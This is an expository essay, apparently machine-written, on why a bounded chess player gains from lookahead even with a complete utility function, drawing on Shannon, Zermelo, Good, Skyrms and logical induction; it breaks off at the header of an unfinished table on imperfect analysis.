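# When looking ahead helps a bounded agent: utility functions and chess search

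## Why would a player who knows its goal look ahead?

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of the chooser's beliefs and wants. A utility function represents the wants by assigning a number to each possible final outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. In chess the outcomes are win, draw and loss, usually given utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. A player with those utilities would value a certain draw as much as a coin toss between winning and losing.

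Lookahead, or search, means working out positions that could follow from the present one and using their estimated values to choose a move now. Chess programmers measure its depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the classic design as a pair of functions. One simulates how people look ahead in their heads, and the other gives each position a numeric score for how good it is. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces that pair from the first chess designs of 1950 to Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and on to the Go program AlphaGo.

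Together, these two ideas make it puzzling that a chess player would gain anything from an hour of thought. Both players see the whole board, there are no dice, and the rules determine which continuations are possible. A player who knows the rules, sees the position and has a number for every result already has everything that determines the best move, and no hidden information is revealed during the hour.

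A player can have reason to look ahead even when its utility function is complete. The mistaken idea that search fills in missing parts of the utility function comes from using one name for three different functions.

### Outcomes, positions and estimates

The utility function scores finished games, such as a win or a draw. It doesn't score positions in unfinished games, such as the one after White's twelfth move.

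The exact value of a position is the utility that the position yields if both sides play perfectly from there. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) uses the common notation, in which the value is +1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a forced loss. (Whether one writes +1, 0, −1 or 1, 0.5, 0 makes no difference to any choice, since one scale is the other stretched and shifted.)

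An evaluation function is a quick estimate of the exact value, made without searching. Claude Shannon (1950) gave an example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and then subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. The half and the tenth were Shannon's rough guesses.

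Shannon's formula can produce almost any number, whereas the exact value of a position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. He thought this was right. A player who is a queen up has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn up may have a very hard one, and the difference matters to anybody who makes mistakes. To an unlimited intellect, both positions are simply wins. Shannon imagined two such intellects, Mr. A and Mr. B, playing a game. They draw colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree a draw.

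The score that a modern chess engine displays already includes lookahead, which is a further source of confusion. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) uses "evaluation" to mean the best score over all legal moves after the engine has searched. Anyone who wants to compare search with evaluation has to look instead at the function that the engine applies to the last position of each line.

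### Where exact values come from

Every chess position has an exact value, and this is a theorem. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of an arbitrary position could be defined objectively, without appealing to a "perfect player" or any other psychological notion. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates his paper and explains his method, which considers all the ways the game could continue from a position. White can force a win within *r* moves exactly when there is a set of continuations that all end in a White win within *r* moves and, wherever Black could have replied differently, the set also contains a continuation that begins the same way but includes the other reply. If no such set exists for any *r*, Zermelo looks for a similar set in which White puts off defeat forever, which amounts to a draw. If that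 set doesn't exist either, Black can force a win.

So each position is won, lost or drawn with best play, whether or not anybody knows which. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) extends the result from chess to every two-player game with complete information, alternating moves and a finite number of stages. Zermelo said that he was not offering a method for practical play.

Schwalbe and Walker find no trace of backward induction in Zermelo's paper, though textbooks often credit him with it. The first proof by that method seems to be von Neumann and Morgenstern's in 1944, and Kuhn first connected Zermelo's name with it in 1953. The method starts from finished games, where the utility function supplies the values, and works back one ply at a time until the current position has a value. With all values counted from White's side, a position is worth the largest of the values one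 move on if White is to move, and the smallest if Black is. This rule, which takes the best value for whoever is to move, is called minimax.

Backward induction starts from the end of a game, and the rules of chess have only recently guaranteed that every game ends. Zermelo allowed games to go on for ever. Shannon relied on the fifty-move rule, but a player has to claim that draw. According to the web page *Chess Problems by Computer*, the number of possible games was therefore unbounded until 1 July 2014, when an automatic seventy-five-move rule took effect. *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) proves that the longest game the international federation's rules now permit lasts 17,697 plies.

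### What exact values leave for search to do

Shannon describes how a player that knew the exact value of every position would play. It would list its legal moves, look up the value of the position each one leads to, and choose a move with the highest value. Such a player would never spoil a won position or lose a drawn one. It would look only one ply ahead, far enough to see where its own moves lead.

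Would a second ply help? Write V for the exact value from White's side, with White to move. A one-ply player scores a move *m* at V(after *m*). A two-ply player goes on to Black's replies and scores *m* at the smallest V among them. But minimax says that

V(after *m*) = the minimum, over Black's replies *r*, of V(after *m*, then *r*).

The two players therefore agree on the score of every move and make the same choice. The same argument applies to each additional ply, so searching deeper adds nothing either.

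Gundawar and colleagues express the condition as a Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming, in which a position's value equals the best value available one step ahead. Their program adds an extra layer of lookahead to an existing chess engine and beats the original engine. The margin tends to shrink as the engine gets closer to perfect play, and a perfect engine would leave no room for improvement.

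A player doesn't need even the single ply of lookahead if it stores an exact value for each *move* in each position, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a Q-factor. It can then choose the move with the largest value without constructing the positions that follow. Shannon's "dictionary" is simpler still, since it lists one correct move for each position. Schmid distinguishes between a policy that a program computes before play and then retrieves, and one that it works out during play. In chess, retrieval looks effortless because somebody else did the search earlier.

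Some games can be played perfectly without searching. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find out who is winning, a player can write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is lost. Otherwise, the player to move can force a win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100, 101), the middle column has a single one, so the position is a win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every count even. This calculation replaces a search of the whole game tree, and Shannon mentions a machine that already played Nim perfectly this way.

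Shannon also considered a version of chess in which players may pass. For that version, he could prove without search that White can always get at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move, White plays it; if not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position with no winning move, so Black can't force a win either. Nobody has found a comparable argument for the real rules, and Shannon doubted that a simple exact formula for chess exists.

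The redundancy argument applies only when both sides play their best. When three moves all hold the draw, their exact values are equal, and a player who hopes for a mistake would want to know which mistakes this opponent tends to make. A player using a table of only three values could also keep choosing moves that preserve the win without ever delivering mate. Shannon's definition of a position prevents this by including the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, so a position about to reach the drawing rule's limit no longer counts as won. Zermelo, who had no stopping rule, accepted as correct only the continuations that win in the fewest moves.

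### A tree with two moves

A small example shows where search helps. White can play L or R. After L, Black chooses between a result worth 1 to White and one worth 0. After R, the result is worth 0.5 whatever Black does. Black will choose 0 after L, so the exact value of L is 0 and the exact value of R is 0.5.

White now has a crude evaluation function, which counts pawns, instead of the exact values. L scores 0.8 because it wins a pawn, and R scores 0.5 because it leaves the material level.

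| White uses | Score of L | Score of R | Move chosen | Result against best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, one ply | 0 | 0.5 | R | 0.5 |
| Exact values, two plies | 0 | 0.5 | R | 0.5 |
| Crude evaluation, one ply | 0.8 | 0.5 | L | 0 |
| Crude evaluation, two plies | 0 | 0.5 | R | 0.5 |

The second ply gains White half a point when White uses the crude evaluation, but with exact values it only reproduces numbers that White already had. White's utilities, the rules and the board are the same in all four rows. Only White's estimate of L changed, falling from 0.8 to 0 because White looked at Black's replies.

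This example favors search because the second ply reaches finished games, where the utility function can replace the estimate. In a real middlegame, the player would also have to estimate the value of the positions two plies down, and those estimates would have errors.

It also assumes that Black replies well. If Black replies badly with probability *p*, then L is worth *p* to White, which is more than R is worth when *p* is above one half. Minimax sets *p* to zero. In Schmid's example, which is closer to chess, one move wins a pawn against any reply, while another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A player who assumes the worst reply chooses the first move.

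Shannon's example is an exchange of queens. White captures Black's queen, and a formula that counts material at that point puts White nine points ahead. Black recaptures on the next ply, which erases the lead.

### Why nobody has the table

Computing the exact value of every chess position is impractical because there are far too many positions. Shannon put the number at roughly 10^43. John Tromp got a better estimate by sampling, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. He drew 2 million positions at random and, with help from other programmers, determined whether each could be reached in a legal game, either by constructing such a game or by proving that none exists. The discussion thread *On the number of chess positions* gives the estimate as (4.822 ± 0.028) × 10^44. Gourion proved that leaving out promoted pieces reduces the number to fewer than 4 × 10^37 diagrams,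 which is still far too many.

People have built exact tables, called endgame tablebases, for positions with few pieces. They use retrograde analysis, which starts from the checkmates and works backward to assign a value to every position in the set. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the tables for seven pieces, which cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions (about 4 × 10^14), according to a comment under Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Chess as a whole has around 10^30 times as many legal positions. The eight-piece tables are only partial, and according to Lichess' *Op1* they already fill 63 TiB. A machine that filled in a billion billion entries every second would need about 15 billion billion years to cover every legal position.

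Searching forward from the start without storing anything is much worse, because the same position can arise through many orders of moves and the search has to examine it again each time. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves per position, which gives about 1,000 ways for White and Black to play one move each, and 10^120 variations over a typical 40-move game. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives a figure nearer 10^106.

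The figure of 10^120 is now famous as "Shannon's number". *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) describes it as an estimated lower bound on the number of final positions in the smallest full-width tree that would settle the value of the starting position. People often mistake it for a count of all possible chess games. Popular Science's *FYI* (2010) treats it as the number of "typical" games and compares it with about 10^81 atoms in the universe. The same article quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who thinks nobody will ever bother to calculate the exact number of games.

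Chess is too large to solve completely. Connect-Four, like chess, has two players, no chance and no hidden information, but it is small enough to solve. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) reports whether each position on the standard board is won, drawn or lost.

### Shannon's compromise

Shannon concluded that perfect chess was impractical and merely legal chess was trivial, so he aimed for skilful play in between. His machine searches all variations to a fixed depth and applies the evaluation function to the positions at the end. The resulting scores are guesses, but minimax passes them back as if they were results. In his worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first of its three moves.

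A formula that counts pieces makes sense only in a quiet position, so Shannon said the machine should follow captures and forcing moves until the position settles before applying the formula. He thought human players calculate in much the same way.

Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, turn this into a general model. An agent picks a tree of future positions starting from the current one, assigns values or estimates to the positions where the tree ends, works backward to the root and moves accordingly. The smallest such tree contains only the agent's own next moves. The largest is the entire remaining game, and for that case they use the name "Zermelo's algorithm", the attribution that Schwalbe and Walker dispute. How far the agent should search depends on how reliable the estimates are. They see no need to go further where local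 information already gives a reliable value, which is the argument about exact values on a smaller scale.

They write that "the search is irrelevant" for a fully rational agent, since such an agent would make the optimal choice anyway. Search matters to a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory or computing power, an idea they trace to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon.

White's utilities for winning, drawing and losing are complete before the first move, and search adds nothing to them. Together with the rules, they imply a value for every position. A logically omniscient agent, one that already knows everything its beliefs imply, would know those values without calculating them. Any other agent must calculate them, estimate them, or train a network whose estimates are good enough to play at grandmaster level without explicit search. Two players can therefore agree exactly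 on what a win is worth and have the same information about the game, yet disagree about who stands better in a position. One of them may also change their mind a minute later without having seen anything new. The statistician I. J. Good called a probability that changes in this way a dynamic probability.

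## Can thinking inform a player who already sees the whole board?

In standard expected-utility theory, thinking alone cannot change an agent's probabilities. They must obey the laws of probability, under which no claim can be more probable than something it implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, which holds whatever else is true, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The agent must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not it has done the calculation.

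The same goes for chess positions. Each one is won, drawn or lost with best play, so the agent must give probability 1 to the correct result and 0 to the other two. It must do this for every position that could arise, which makes it logically omniscient. An hour of analysis wouldn't change any of its probabilities, so the analysis would have no value to it.

The usual defence of the laws of probability makes this hard to escape. An agent whose probabilities break the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. By this standard, anyone who hasn't solved chess is irrational. For example, a player might think a sacrifice has a 40% chance of winning by force, when a bookmaker has worked out that it does win. If the player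 sells the bookmaker a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the sacrifice wins, the player is certain to lose 60 cents.

### Savage's proverb

The statistician Leonard Savage knew that his theory was too demanding. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he defines an act as something that attaches a consequence to each possible state of the world. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage can treat a series of decisions as one decision because "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" counts as a single act. A chess strategy is also a single act. It specifies a reply to everything the opponent might do, and the player picks it before the first move.

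Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first proverb would require a person to examine every possible policy for the rest of their life in full detail and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being can do anything remotely like it, not because the person might later regret the choice. He said people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, however narrowly they limit the states and acts they consider.

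Savage still kept the "look before you leap" principle. He argued that people who put off decisions until they have to make them are confining their attention to a world small enough for them to apply the principle within it. A chess player who compares two candidate moves and ignores the other thirty is doing something like this. Savage couldn't give criteria for choosing the small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. His theory therefore doesn't help the player decide how much of the game tree to consider.

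The economist Ken Binmore thinks that later decision theorists have forgotten this restriction. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with each other. The agent makes them consistent by testing its snap judgements against one another and revising them until they fit. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais when they turned out to be inconsistent. The agent has to finish all of this thinking before the axioms apply.

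Binmore also says that a game is a small world "almost by definition", which is hard to reconcile with Savage's comment about chess. The rules fix in advance everything that can happen in a game, so no player will meet an event that wasn't on the list of possibilities. But Binmore's own test is whether someone can examine every possible situation before starting, and chess players can't come close to doing that. When an opponent plays a legal move that the player hadn't considered, the player should think again. Binmore gives the same advice for large worlds, where people skip some implications because they lack the computing power to follow them all up.

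Savage had a remedy for uncertainty about the consequences of an act. If a cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the list of states should grow from two to four to cover both answers. A chess player could try the same, with one state in which a sacrifice wins by force and another in which it doesn't. But while all four of the cook's states are possible, one of the player's two states contradicts the rules of chess, and the laws of probability assign a contradiction zero probability. The remedy works for chess only if the theory lets a player give an impossible state positive probability until somebody finds the contradiction.

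### Good's repair

I. J. Good proposed a change of this kind in 1950. The standard theory requires certainty about B, given A, whenever A implies B. Good required it only once the person has *seen* that A implies B. Before then, the person may give B an intermediate probability, which calculation may raise or lower.

His example was the millionth digit of π. Somebody who hasn't calculated it can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. After calculating it, they give one digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0, although they have observed nothing new about the world.

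Good applied the idea to chess in his essay *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). He treated analysis as a way to improve a player's estimates of the probabilities of winning, drawing and losing. Suppose a player gives a position a 30% chance of a win, 50% of a draw and 20% of a loss. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the position is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A few minutes later the player notices a defence for the opponent and changes the figures to 10%, 60% and 30%. The position is now worth 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and a move that looked second-best may now be the best.

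Good held that anything a person could calculate from what they already know carries only "dynamic information", which is news to a bounded agent but not to an omniscient one. (Later researchers have tried to measure information for limited computers.)

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. This uncertainty is empirical, and thinking can't remove it. They may instead be unsure because the program computes whether some distant digit of π is odd or even, and they haven't had time to work that out themselves. More thinking can remove this logical uncertainty.

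A chess player usually faces both logical and empirical uncertainty. The player may not know whether a sacrifice wins against every defence, which is a logical question that analysing the position could in principle settle. The player may also not know whether this opponent will find the right defence with two minutes left, which is an empirical question. The probability of winning depends on both, so Good's estimates of winning, drawing and losing combine them. To remove the empirical uncertainty, the examples below assume that the opponent always finds the best reply.

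The philosopher Ian Hacking developed a similar idea in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He counted a claim as possible for a person as long as that person doesn't know it to be false, even if logic rules it out. He pointed out that a person can know one claim, know that it implies another and still not know the other, because they have never put the two together. On his account, the chess player's two states can both remain possible until analysis eliminates one.

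Both proposals allow a bounded player to be unsure, but neither specifies how unsure the player should be. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize the whole family of relaxed rules for leaving open how to assign probabilities before anyone has proved the implication. Under Good's change, a person can assign probability 0.9 to the millionth digit of π being 7, for no reason, without breaking any of the remaining rules. If a player's starting estimates can be arbitrary, it isn't obvious why revising them by thinking should improve them.

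### Why free information never lowers expected utility

Good also proved the best-known theorem on why information is worth having, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If an observation is free, an agent never expects to do worse by observing before it chooses than by choosing now, and it expects to do better if there is any chance that the observation will change its choice.

The proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out roughly as follows. The agent can choose among several acts, and the observation has several possible results. For each result *k* and act *j*, let

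g(k, j) = (probability of result *k*) × (expected utility of act *j*, given result *k*).

The expected utility of act *j* today is the sum of g(k, j) over all results, since today's expectation is the average of the expectations the agent would have after each result. An agent that chooses today picks one act for all results:

value of choosing now = the maximum, over acts *j*, of the sum over results *k* of g(k, j).

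An agent that waits can pick a different act for each result:

value of choosing later = the sum, over results *k*, of the maximum over acts *j* of g(k, j).

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Let *b* be the act that is best today. After any result *k*, the agent could still choose *b*, so the largest g(k, j) is at least g(k, b). Summing over all results shows that the value of choosing later is at least the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if *b* remains a best choice after every possible result.

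Good didn't claim that the idea was new. Savage had proved a version in 1954, and Skyrms found the argument in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) adds a neglected forerunner, a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

### A safe move or a sacrifice

Suppose a player has two moves. The safe move guarantees a draw, worth 0.5. The sacrifice either wins by force or loses, and the player gives the win a probability of 0.4. Without further analysis, the sacrifice is worth 0.4, so the player makes the safe move and expects 0.5.

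Now the player can have a perfect analysis for free. With probability 0.4 it will show that the sacrifice wins, and the player will play it and score 1. With probability 0.6 it will show that the sacrifice loses, and the player will make the safe move and score 0.5. The expected utility is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7,

so the analysis is worth 0.2. The whole gain comes from the case in which the sacrifice works, because otherwise the player makes the safe move with or without analysis.

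A logically omniscient player gains nothing from the same offer, because it already knows whether the sacrifice wins. Without the offer, it would still play the sacrifice if that wins and the safe move if the sacrifice loses.

The gain depends on how close the decision is. If *p* is the probability that the sacrifice wins, perfect analysis is worth 0.5*p* when *p* is below one half, and 0.5(1 − *p*) when it is above. The gain is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it reaches 0.25, and it falls to zero when the player is already certain. At *p* = 0.95 it is only 0.025. Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best act against *p*. The curve bends upward, and the value of finding out is the vertical gap between the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

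Ramsey then considered evidence that bears on a question without settling it, which is what most chess analysis provides. Suppose an incomplete analysis will either raise the player's estimate to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2, with equal chances. At 0.6 the player sacrifices and expects 0.6, and at 0.2 the player makes the safe move and expects 0.5. The average is 0.55, so the analysis is worth 0.05 more than making the safe move without it. If the analysis could only move the estimate to 0.45 or 0.35, it would be worth nothing, because the player would make the safe move either way.

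### Does the theorem cover thought?

Good's proof is about observations, and a player who analyses a position makes none. The proof also assumes that the agent updates by conditioning, which means that its new probability for any claim is its old probability for that claim given what it has learned. Conditioning can't represent a mathematical discovery under the standard theory, because the agent already gives every theorem probability 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing.

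Even ordinary learning doesn't always fit the rule of conditioning on evidence. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, borrows an example in which a listener is about to hear a recording of either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud reading Shakespeare, and gives each actor about a 50% chance. After a few words the listener is 90% sure that it is Gielgud, but can't say what in the voice made the difference. No sentence describes the evidence, so there is nothing to condition on. Chess players are often in this position. They look at a line for a while and come to think the attack is probably good enough, without having proved anything.

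Jeffrey's rule for such cases, probability kinematics, changes the probabilities of the competing hypotheses but keeps all probabilities conditional on each hypothesis the same. If the listener thought that Olivier had probably loved Vivien Leigh and that Gielgud probably hadn't, hearing the voice changes how likely it is that the reader, whoever he is, loved her, but it changes neither of those opinions. Jeffrey thinks the rule is correct exactly when the conditional probabilities stay the same. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one hypothesis becomes certain. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's result still holds when an agent learns by Jeffrey's rule.

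Skyrms removed almost all the remaining structure. He considered a person who expects no observation, is "just going to think about some subject matter", and hopes for an "aha" moment. This is Good's dynamic probability. Skyrms asked what such a person must believe about the coming change of mind for the theorem to survive, and he found that one condition is enough. For any claim *q*,

P(*q*, given that my later probability for *q* will be *x*) = *x*.

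A player who meets this condition trusts the judgment they will reach later. If they learned now that they would end up 60% sure the sacrifice works, they would immediately become 60% sure of it.

The player's present probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. If a player thinks the sacrifice has a 40% chance of working now but fully expects to think 60% after analysis, their probability isn't a martingale. They should either raise the estimate right away or stop trusting the analysis.

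The martingale property isn't enough by itself. Suppose confused analysis will move the player's estimate to 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, regardless of whether the sacrifice works. The average is still 0.4, so the property holds. But half the time the player will play a sacrifice that they currently think has only a 40% chance of winning. The table compares this case with the others. In every row the player starts at 0.4 and will act on the later estimate.

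| Analysis | Later estimate that the sacrifice wins | Chance that it wins, given that estimate | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Perfect | 1 (with probability 0.4) or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.7 |
| Incomplete but sound | 0.6 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Confused | 0.6 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.4 either way | 0.45 |
| Wishful | always 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

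Wishful analysis and confused analysis both leave the player worse off than no analysis, though only wishful analysis breaks the martingale property. Skyrms's condition rules out both. His proof uses it first to guarantee that the later estimates average out to the present one, and again to guarantee that the present self should expect the later self to score what that later self expects to score.

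The condition concerns what players believe about their own analysis, and a real player may be wrong about that. Someone who wishfully overrates attacks, and doesn't know it, will expect to gain from analysis and be disappointed. A player could check for such errors with endgame tablebases, by writing down an estimated chance of winning after analysing each of several hundred endgames and then looking up how many of the positions marked "60%" were really won. If the figure is close to 60%, and the same holds for other percentages, the estimates made after analysis deserve the trust that the theorem requires.

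Thinking can raise a player's expected utility and still lead to a worse result in a particular game. In the row for incomplete but sound analysis, the player who reaches 0.6 will sacrifice and, four times in ten, lose a game that the safe move would have drawn. The theorem guarantees only that the average is higher by the player's own estimate beforehand.

### Other assumptions in the proof

Skyrms points out that Good's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is sure it will choose the act that is best by its later beliefs. He imagines a compulsive loser who draws all the right conclusions from an experiment and then picks the worst act available. A chess player who works out that a sacrifice fails and then plays it anyway, out of excitement, would also get nothing from the analysis.

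The agent must also expect to update properly. In Skyrms's example, a prisoner believes that his captor is about to insert a mindworm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has good reason to turn the experiment down. A very tired player might have a milder reason of the same kind to trust a first impression over another twenty minutes of calculation.

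The theorem also requires that finding out not change what the agent wants to find out about. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. Costello says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago. Thought is safer than many experiments in this respect, because analysing a position doesn't alter its exact value. It does use clock time, but that falls under a separate condition, since the theorem covers only free information.

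Finally, the theorem depends on Savage's version of decision theory and fails in some others. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that it fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent judges an act by how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed the act. The agent may take an opaque box, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, or take both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. An experimenter has put the million in only if her test predicted that the agent would take just the opaque box, and the agent thinks her prediction is probably right whichever choice it makes. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there.

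Now the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box before the agent chooses, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An evidential agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. Agreeing to look is therefore a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the agent refuses the free information. The choice between a safe move and a sacrifice involves no such predictor, and all the examples above use Savage's theory.

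### Logical induction

Skyrms showed what a player must believe about their own thinking for the theorem to apply. He didn't show whether a bounded agent could have such beliefs in a principled way, or where its estimates should come from before it has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues give the most developed answer to both questions.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a claim a probability of 50% one day, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. A slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems as trading goes on. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

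Logical induction uses a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who had solved chess could exploit any bounded player, so meeting the original ban requires omniscience. A logical inductor only has to withstand traders with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can do this. For any one trader, there are prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. Each day, the program combines more traders into one and sets prices from which the combined trader can't profit.

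The arbitrary estimates that Good's change permitted are now ruled out, at least in the long run. Suppose nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, and the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A simple trader could sell one share for every new digit and pay out on only about a tenth of them. The trader would keep profiting unless the price approached 10 cents, the figure Good thought reasonable for the millionth digit.

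Two further results correspond closely to the conditions for Good's theorem. The first is the martingale property, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update". For any efficiently generated sequence of claims, the reasoner's probability today approximately equals the probability it expects to have at a chosen later date, and the error vanishes over time. The second is self-trust, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes as logical inductors placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". If the reasoner supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above *p*, then on that supposition it already gives the claim a probability of at least about *p*.

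The self-trust has to be approximate because some claims refer to the reasoner's own beliefs. For example, a friend with a brain scanner might ask how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you make the claim false, and if you become confident that you won't, you make it true. A logical inductor gives such claims probabilities that approach 80%. An agent facing such a claim can know that a particular later belief would be mistaken, so Skyrms's condition can't hold exactly for every claim. "This sacrifice wins by force" doesn't cause this problem because it isn't about anyone's beliefs.

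Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Their program has twelve of them, and no program could have all seventeen because some conflict. They designed it only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed. They take this as evidence that being hard to exploit captures part of what it means to reason well about logical facts.

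The results are still of very little use to a chess player. They hold in the limit, or with errors that may shrink very slowly. The price of "this sacrifice wins by force" must eventually reach the truth, because the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove the claim, but nothing limits how wrong the price may be before then. Chess has a finite number of positions, and a guarantee about the limit of an infinite sequence puts no useful bound on the error in the estimate for any one of them. The program is also so inefficient that Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical".

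A logical inductor also doesn't decide what to think about. In 1967 Savage asked for a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the properties their program lacks. A player with ten minutes left needs to decide whether to spend them on the sacrifice, the safe move or neither, but a logical inductor would go on revising its prices for every mathematical claim it has reached, whether or not the claim is relevant to the game.

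## When is more lookahead worth its cost?

A chess player can't analyse every line, so choosing what to analyse, and when to stop and move, is a decision under uncertainty in its own right. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a paper from 1989, proposed making this decision the way one would make any other, by comparing expected utilities. They applied the method to high-stakes medical decisions. The quantity to estimate is the value of computation:

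value of computation = (expected utility of the move chosen after the calculation) − (expected utility of the move chosen now) − (cost of the time).

The player estimates all three terms before calculating, using present probabilities. By Good's theorem, the first term is never smaller than the second for a player who trusts their later estimates, so only the cost of time can make the value negative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves the same inequality for computations in general by a similar argument.

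In chess, a minute of analysis is worth spending now only if it would improve the expected result at least as much as it would later in the game. If ten minutes of analysis would raise the expected result by 0.10 on this move and by 0.12 on a later one, the player should save the ten minutes. Tuisov's theory covers only procedures that finish deliberating before they act, so a player dividing one clock among forty moves has to estimate the value of each minute by some other means.

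A calculation that can't change the move is worthless, however much it improves the player's estimates. This is obvious when there is only one legal move, but it is also true when White has a move worth about 0.9 and no other move worth more than 0.3. Spending an hour to find out whether the best move is worth 0.85 or 0.95 would make White's estimate more accurate, but it wouldn't change the move or the result of the game.

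For the same reason, a player shouldn't choose a calculation just because it gives the most information. Tuisov gives an example, restated here with simple numbers. White's plan depends on two unrelated yes-or-no questions. On the first, the chances are even, and a wrong guess loses 0.02 points. On the second, the likelier answer is right nine times in ten, but a wrong guess loses a whole point. Settling the first question gives 1 bit of information, and settling the second gives only 0.47 bits. But settling the first prevents an average loss of 0.01 points, while settling the second prevents an average loss of 0.1, ten times as much. Tuisov proves that always seeking the most information can do worse than the best choice by an arbitrarily large factor.

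The information a calculation yields limits how much it can be worth. If a wrong decision can lower the player's utility by at most L, and the calculation yields I units of information (measured with natural logarithms), then its value before subtracting the cost of calculating is at most L × √(I/2).

### Analysis that is right 80% of the time

In the earlier example, the safe move guaranteed a draw, worth 0.5. The sacrifice had a 40% chance of winning by force and otherwise lost. A perfect analysis was worth 0.2. Now suppose the analysis is right only 80% of the time, whether the sacrifice wins or loses.

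| Verdict | Probability of this verdict | Chance that the sacrifice wins | Best move | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
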